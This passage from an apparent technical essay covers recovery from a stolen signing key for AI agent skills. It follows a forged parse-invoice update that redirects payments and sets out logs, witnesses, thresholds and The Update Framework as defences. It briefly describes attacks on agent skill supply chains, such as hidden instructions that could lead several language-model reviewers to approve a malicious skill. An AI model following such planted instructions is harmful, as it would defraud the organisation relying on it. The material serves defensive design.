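Many designs assume that the key is safe. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere rules out an attacker who has compromised the operator's signing key, the loader program or the storage of its audit log. The theorem of Wu and colleagues and the signed Git log of Torres-Arias and colleagues rely on similar assumptions. Excluding key theft is reasonable for showing what a signature achieves under normal conditions, but it gives the operator no guidance after a theft.

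As a safeguard, Metere's loader locks its list of authorised signers at startup. The lock has no override, so the operator can't remove a stolen key until the next restart. Metere lists removing a signer during a session as an open problem. Ideally, the loader would drop that signer's skills the next time the agent tried to act, instead of keeping them until the session ends.

In the later paper on formal verification, Metere treats a stolen key as the risk that remains once the other defences have worked. A loader at the "formal" level reanalyses the scripts itself, so a valid signature can't hide a type of action that the skill hasn't declared. A thief who wants parse-invoice to delete files must add file deletion to its public list of actions, where a reviewer might notice it. Metere expects records from systems such as Sigstore and SLSA to reduce the risk further, leaving mainly the compromise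 of a keyholder, a weakness that all signed software shares. Metere also points out that a well-protected build service will attest a malicious skill just as it would a harmless one.

That remaining weakness is large for the accounts department. The malicious E7 writes a payment record, as parse-invoice is supposed to, and only the account number is wrong. It performs no new type of action, so its proof would be genuine and the thief would not have to declare anything suspicious.

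*OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a system for registering and finding agents, skills and other tools. Organisations called Registrars submit each skill, and a central service called Root checks and signs the accepted version. According to Xu, someone who compromises Root's key can sign false records that look valid. Ordinary signature checks within the system can't detect these records, because everyone in the system takes Root's signature as the final proof that a record is genuine.

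Stealing a lesser key does less damage in this system. To replace an existing skill, a thief with a Registrar's key would also need authorisation from the skill's current controller, the party with the right to update it. But a controller can name a successor, so a thief with the controller's key could try to transfer control of the skill. If the system accepted the change, it would then reject updates from the rightful owner, who could no longer publish a correction through the normal process.

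Xu recommends planning key changes so that readers can distinguish old, genuine Root records from forged ones, and publishing the period in which each key is valid. Readers can then reject a record dated after its key expired. A thief can still sign a record today and date it within the valid period, and readers can't detect this without independent evidence of when the record existed. Xu also suggests protecting Root's keys more strongly, requiring several parties to agree on decisions about the system's operators, and keeping audit logs.

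Pico acknowledges that a thief could issue valid tokens until the publisher revokes the key, and that the publisher has to learn of the theft some other way. Each token contains a web address where users can check whether the publisher has revoked it. But the thief signs the whole token, including that address, so they could substitute one that always reports the token as valid. The checking program should therefore use a revocation address it obtained independently, before the theft.

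## Outside witnesses, divided keys and recovery

The accounts department can't rule out the theft of the curator's signing key, but it can make a stolen key less useful. If every approval needs several keys, a thief with only one can't forge an approval. A public log can reveal a forged entry after the thief has signed it, and independent timestamps limit how far the thief can backdate one. After a theft, the department still has to replace the key and repair the ledger.

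### Transparency logs

An auditor who has kept the hash of E6 can detect a rewritten history, but only for that skill and up to E6. A transparency log can do this for every skill. It is a public append-only log run by someone other than the curator, and the curator submits every signed entry to it. A thief can still sign an entry, but the log can reveal the forgery if computers refuse entries that are missing from it and somebody reads it.

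The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry together with its signatures, hashes the results in pairs, and continues in the same way until one hash, the root hash, is left. Suppose the log holds the first eight entries of parse-invoice, and h1 to h8 are their hashes:

```
                    root hash
           ┌────────────┴────────────┐
           P                         Q
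      ┌────┴────┐               ┌────┴────┐
      A         B               C         D
    ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐           ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐
    h1  h2    h3  h4          h5  h6    h7  h8
```

Here A = H(h1, h2), P = H(A, B), and the root hash is H(P, Q). The operator regularly signs a checkpoint containing the number of entries and the root hash.

An inclusion proof shows that the tree contains a certain entry. To prove that E6 is in the log, the server sends only h5, D and P. A computer that already has the checkpoint then takes these steps:

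1. Hash E6 and its signatures to get h6.
2. Compute C = H(h5, h6).
3. Compute Q = H(C, D).
4. Compute H(P, Q) and compare it with the root hash in the checkpoint.

If E6 were not in the tree, nobody could feasibly find three hashes that lead to the right result. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

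A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains all of an older one. Suppose the auditor kept the checkpoint from 3 June, when the log had six entries. The root hash was then H(P, C). The operator now sends P, C and D, and the auditor makes two comparisons:

- H(P, C) must match the old root hash.
- H(P, H(C, D)) must match the new one.

If both match, the first six entries haven't changed. If someone had replaced E3, B and P would have changed, and no single value of P would give both root hashes.

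The auditor can make this comparison only because they kept the old checkpoint. If nobody has kept one, an operator can alter a record and recompute the whole tree without anyone noticing, according to *Verifiable data structures*, a page from transparency.dev, an open-source project for such logs. The page advises operators to distribute their root hashes widely and users to save them.

### Witnesses against a divided log

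A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing the Zurich office one that contains the forged E8 and the curator one that doesn't. Every inclusion and consistency proof would be valid within its own tree, so neither reader would notice anything wrong.

A witness makes this harder by checking the log on everyone's behalf. It stores the last checkpoint it signed and countersigns a new one only if the operator provides a valid consistency proof between the two. Computers reject any checkpoint without enough countersignatures. A witness needs only the checkpoints and the hashes in the proofs, so an outside company could serve as one without seeing the department's skills.

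If computers require countersignatures from two of three witnesses, an operator can still show two histories with the help of one dishonest witness. The dishonest witness signs both histories, and each honest witness signs the one it has seen. If computers require three of four, the operator needs two dishonest witnesses, because any two groups of three out of four share at least two members.

Readers can also check up on an operator afterwards. In Laurie's draft standard for logs of website certificates, anyone who holds a log's signed promise to include a certificate can later demand an inclusion proof. If the operator can't supply one, the promise is evidence against it. This check doesn't delay the reader, but it reveals that a certificate is missing from the log only after the reader has accepted it.

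Wu and colleagues propose a signed gate with an append-only admission log, but the curator controls the log. Someone who has taken over the curator's computer might control it too, so the log would need outside witnesses to be useful after a theft.

### Why someone has to read the entries

Even a log that is run honestly will accept E8, because the thief's signature is valid. According to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, checking that the operator behaves correctly is a separate task from checking that the entries are safe to rely on. People often do only some of these checks and assume they have verified everything.

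The curator could run a monitor, a program that downloads every new entry and compares it with a list of the approvals the curator remembers making. The list has to be on a different machine from the signing key. A monitor that ran every hour would have revealed the forged E8 on 18 June, 13 days before the department discovered the theft. The monitor wouldn't reveal an entry that the thief had tricked the curator into signing.

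An alarm comes too late for computers that install a new version within minutes. The department can have them wait a day before accepting a new head, which gives the curator time to respond. Urgent reverts should be exempt from this wait. OWASP suggests a two-person rule for emergency updates, which would keep a thief with one key from using the exemption.

OWASP also recommends that skill registries log every publication, update and deletion. Its sample program downloads a skill's log entries from a server and looks for the expected hash among them, but it doesn't check an inclusion proof or a signed checkpoint. A dishonest server could therefore add the hash only to the list it sends to one reader. Bhardwaj lists transparency logs for skill publication as future work.

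### Independent timestamps

A thief can write any date on a forged entry, so the department needs a date from someone else. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), by Haber and Stornetta, describes a service that dates documents without reading them. The client sends a hash of the document, and the service returns a signed certificate containing the hash, the time and a link to the previous certificate. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert a certificate into the chain after other clients had already received the later ones.

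A transparency log can provide the same evidence by recording when it adds each entry. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes Sello, a system in which online services sign receipts for an AI agent's actions. Sello uses the log's recorded time to decide which signatures remain valid after a key is stolen. Each revoked key has a cut-off time, and readers reject any receipt the log added at or after it. They still accept earlier receipts, and they ignore the date that the service itself wrote.

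The department has to set the cut-off at 5 June, when the doubtful interval starts. If it used 1 July, the day it discovered the theft, computers would still accept the forged entry, E8, which entered the log on 18 June. With the 5 June cut-off, E6 remains valid, but E7, E8 and E9 all lose their approval, even though the curator really signed E7 and E9. Timestamps therefore limit backdating, but they don't show which entry after the cut-off is forged.

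### Requiring several keys

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, examined the update systems of their day and found that those with signed files relied on a single key's signature. They recommend a t-of-n threshold, where computers accept an approval only if at least t of n named keys have signed it. A thief with t − 1 keys can't forge an approval, so a threshold prevents misuse that a log could only reveal. The checking program has to count distinct keys, or a thief could reach the threshold by signing repeatedly with the same one.

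Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each of three keys, independently of the others. With two-of-three signing, the thief succeeds by stealing exactly two keys or all three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

Keys can also get lost. Suppose each key separately has a 5% chance of this, for example because a device breaks:

| Rule | Thief can forge approvals | Department can no longer approve |
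|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| One of three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Two-of-three signing protects against both theft and device failure better than a single key does. Requiring all three keys gives the best protection against theft, but one broken device then blocks every approval.

These figures hold only if the thefts are independent. If all three keys are on one machine that the agent can use, a single break-in or hidden instruction may be enough to obtain three signatures. If the chance of that is 5%, the department is no safer than with one key. Even a 2% chance of an event that exposes all three keys at once, such as a breach of the service that holds their backups, raises the total risk to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%, almost four times the original figure.

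The signers' decisions also have to be independent. Samuel and colleagues treat an attacker who can get arbitrary files signed as if the attacker had the key. Three reviewers with separate devices could all approve E8 if they rely on the same compromised server to display the files. Each reviewer should therefore compute the entry hash on their own computer. Three language models that read the same skill might all follow the same hidden instruction, so giving each its own key adds little protection.

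A threshold also has to apply to the signature that readers check. In OpenAgenet, which Xu describes, a committee can decide by threshold which organisations may submit skills, but a single service, Root, signs the accepted records. Someone who stole Root's key couldn't authorise a new organisation without the committee, but could still sign a false record for a skill.

### Separate roles in The Update Framework

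Samuel and colleagues combined thresholds with separate roles in The Update Framework, an open specification for secure software updates. It has four main roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | In the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys and thresholds for every role | Any two of three managers |
| Targets | The digests of the approved files | The curator |
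| Snapshot | The current version of every list of approved files | A release manager |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, with a short expiry date | An automatic program |

Only the timestamp key has to be on a networked computer, because the program uses it so often. The Update Framework recommends keeping the other three roles' keys offline, for example on a separate machine or a special device. It also forbids automated keys for any role that computers ultimately trust for the files they install. The agent therefore can't sign automatically with the curator's key, which slows it down if it revises its skills every night.

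Samuel and colleagues analysed what a thief gains from each role in their original design, where the snapshot role was called "release". The thief also has to control what the server sends:

- With the timestamp key alone, the thief can keep computers on an old version until one of the other signed files expires.
- With the timestamp and snapshot keys, the thief can also combine files that were never current at the same time.
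- With the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys, the thief can install malicious files.
- With enough root keys, the thief can appoint new keys for every role and do all of these things.

An attacker can't install anything with the targets key alone. But Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that some projects will automate the timestamp and snapshot roles and store their keys less securely. In those projects, the targets key may be the only serious obstacle.

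Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can withhold updates. If the timestamp statement is valid for one day, a computer that hasn't received word of a revert will detect within a day that its information is out of date. It still can't get the revert until it reaches an honest server, but it can stop making payments and alert someone.

The root keys also let a project replace a stolen key safely. When Fedora, a Linux distribution, discovered a break-in on its signing server in August 2008, it used the possibly stolen key to sign the package that delivered the new key. A thief with the old key could have sent users a false replacement in the same way. With The Update Framework, the project uses its root keys to sign a new list that leaves out the stolen key.

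The root keys can also change. If the first list requires two root signatures and the second requires three, the second list needs at least two signatures from the old root keys and three from the new ones. A computer that has been switched off for a year downloads every list it missed and checks them in order, starting with the keys it already had. But if a thief obtains enough root keys to meet the threshold, a secure recovery is nearly impossible, according to the specification. An administrator would have to install new root keys directly on each computer, and should assume that the computers already contain malware.

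A thief could also sign a head statement with a very high version number. Computers that accepted it would reject every genuine update as too old. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. When the root role replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, computers delete their saved timestamp and snapshot files, along with the version numbers in them, and can accept genuine updates again.

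### Keys that change every day

*A Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) limits backdating without an outside service. The public key stays the same for years, but the signer replaces the secret key at the end of each period, such as a day:

secret for day i + 1 = F(secret for day i)

The signer then erases the old secret. F is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. In Bellare and Miner's scheme, F squares numbers modulo a large number N, and the signer discards the prime factors of N after creating the key. Reversing F would mean finding square roots modulo N, which is as hard as factoring N. Every signature includes its day, which the verification program uses to check it.

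A thief who copies the secret on 10 June can compute the secrets for 11 June and every later day, but not those for earlier days. The thief therefore can't sign a malicious entry as if the curator had approved it on 2 June. Signatures from 10 June onwards have no such protection, so nobody can tell the genuine approval of E7 from the forged approval of E8.

The thief can also still forge the history from E3 onwards, dating every forged signature 10 June or later. A new computer without an outside checkpoint might accept the forged history.

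The protection also depends on erasing every copy of the old secret. If a backup from 1 June contains that day's secret, a thief who finds it can compute all the later ones. So the curator has to exclude the secret from ordinary backups, which makes it easier to lose.

### Recovering from a stolen key

Suppose the department uses a transparency log, and any two of its three managers can sign with the root keys. When the department discovers the theft on 1 July, it takes these steps:

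1. Freeze the head. Two managers sign an order that no computer may accept a new entry for parse-invoice, and the department stops its agents from paying suppliers. The curator's key is no use for this order because the thief could sign another one to cancel it.
2. Find the last checkpoint known to predate the theft. This is the auditor's checkpoint from 3 June, because the doubtful interval starts on 5 June. A consistency proof confirms that E1 to E6 are still in the log unchanged.
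3. Revoke the key. The curator creates a new key pair on a clean computer. The managers sign a new key list that includes the new public key and sets a cut-off of 5 June for the old one. Computers still accept the approval of E6 but reject those of E7, E8 and E9. The curator also checks any content hashes that someone has blocked since 5 June, in case the thief blocked a good version.
4. Re-examine the later entries. A reviewer compares each one with its parent and repeats the tests, this time checking the account numbers as well as the totals. E7 passes, while E8 and E9 fail because of the changed account number. The department also searches for skills that have E8 or E9 among their recorded sources.
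5. Re-sign what survives. The curator approves E7 with the new key, which doesn't change its entry hash. The curator blocks the content hashes of E8 and E9.
6. Revert. The curator adds E10 with the files of E7, number 10, E9 as its parent and the theft as its reason. Computers that last accepted E9 can install E10 once the managers lift the freeze. The forged entry stays in the history as evidence.
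7. Notify users. The department sends the content hashes of E8 and E9 to everyone who may have a copy. It restarts agents that loaded either version, traces the payments that those agents made and informs the bank.

If the review in the fourth step takes several days, the department can revert to the files of E6 and bring back sales tax later. The agent can redo the small correction from E9, starting from the files of E10.

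Red Hat's experience in 2008 shows why the department has to prepare for this. An attacker got Red Hat's system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. The company believed its special hardware had kept the key from being copied, but Samuel and colleagues report that there was no secure way to revoke the key or to withdraw users' trust in the malicious packages.

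### Copies that a revocation doesn't reach

The department can notify its own offices, but it may not know who else has copied E8. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* finds that the Agent Skills format has no mechanism for carrying a revocation to installed copies, because users copy a skill as a folder of files and don't fetch it from an authoritative source each time. A revised version of the paper, covering events up to August 2026, still reports this gap.

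In the July 2026 attack that Zenity Labs investigated, the hosting platforms removed the malicious skills within twelve hours of learning about them, but copies remained in other repositories, on websites that had duplicated the listing and on users' machines. The attackers had also put the same installation file in seven places, so removing it from one left it in the other six.

Some tools and proposals partly address revocation. *TessIndex* (2026) describes a registry that excludes revoked skills from searches and may keep their records for audits, but this doesn't delete installed copies. Pico's signed tokens include the address of a service for checking revocations, but AgentLair, the company behind the scheme, listed that service as not yet built. NVIDIA tells users to verify a skill's signature and certificate, but its checklist has no step for checking whether the key has been revoked.

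A signing tool called skillsign, listed on the marketplace ClawHub (2026), added key revocation and checks that account for when something was signed. Its listing showed 2,504 downloads but only three current installations. These counts can be incomplete, but there is little sign of wide adoption.

A central store avoids the problem by not giving agents permanent copies. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, which builds skills from records of an agent's earlier work. If a person deletes one of those records, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable at once, and the system schedules a repair. This would quickly withdraw material derived from a harmful document, but every agent depends on the store being online and trustworthy.

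An organisation can get some of the same benefit by keeping approved skills on an internal server, as OWASP recommends. If the accounts department's agents check that server for the current head before each session, they detect a revocation the next time they start. Anyone outside the department who copied the folder still has to find out about the revocation another way.

### What the protection costs

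Each extra signature slows down updates. Suppose the department has 50 skills and the agent revises each one once a week, or about ten revisions per working day. If two people each spend 15 minutes on every revision, they need five hours a day between them. They might start approving changes without reading them, and the second signature would then add little.

The department can reduce the work by requiring two human approvals only for skills that can make payments, send messages or read passwords. Other skills can run in a sandbox with one approval. The curator has to check that a revision doesn't give a sandboxed skill any of the abilities that require two approvals. Zep Agent Skills has a similar option, which requires a person's approval for skills that use selected tools.

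*Towards Secure Agent Skills* suggests another compromise, requiring users to approve a skill again only if an update changes its behavior by more than a set amount. That change is hard to measure. Liu and colleagues found that harmful edits often left a skill's similarity fingerprint almost unchanged, and a single wrong account number would probably do the same.

Expiry dates also cause failures without any attack. If the program that signs the daily timestamp stops on a Friday evening, computers will refuse updates by Saturday night. A one-week limit causes fewer interruptions, but it lets an attacker withhold a revert for up to a week before the computers detect it.

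A public log can accidentally reveal details that may be confidential, such as the name of a skill, the dates of its revisions or remarks about a supplier's invoices. To avoid this, the department can publish only the hash of each entry, adding a random value to the metadata before hashing so that nobody can confirm a guess at the contents by hashing it. Outside monitors then can't read the entries, so the department has to check them itself.

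Looking up a log entry can also compromise privacy. For website certificates, agwa.name (2018) explains that requesting an inclusion proof reveals to the log's operator which site the user visited. If the request goes through the browser's maker, the maker learns this instead. A skill server can avoid the problem by delivering the inclusion proof with the files, so the computer doesn't need to request it.
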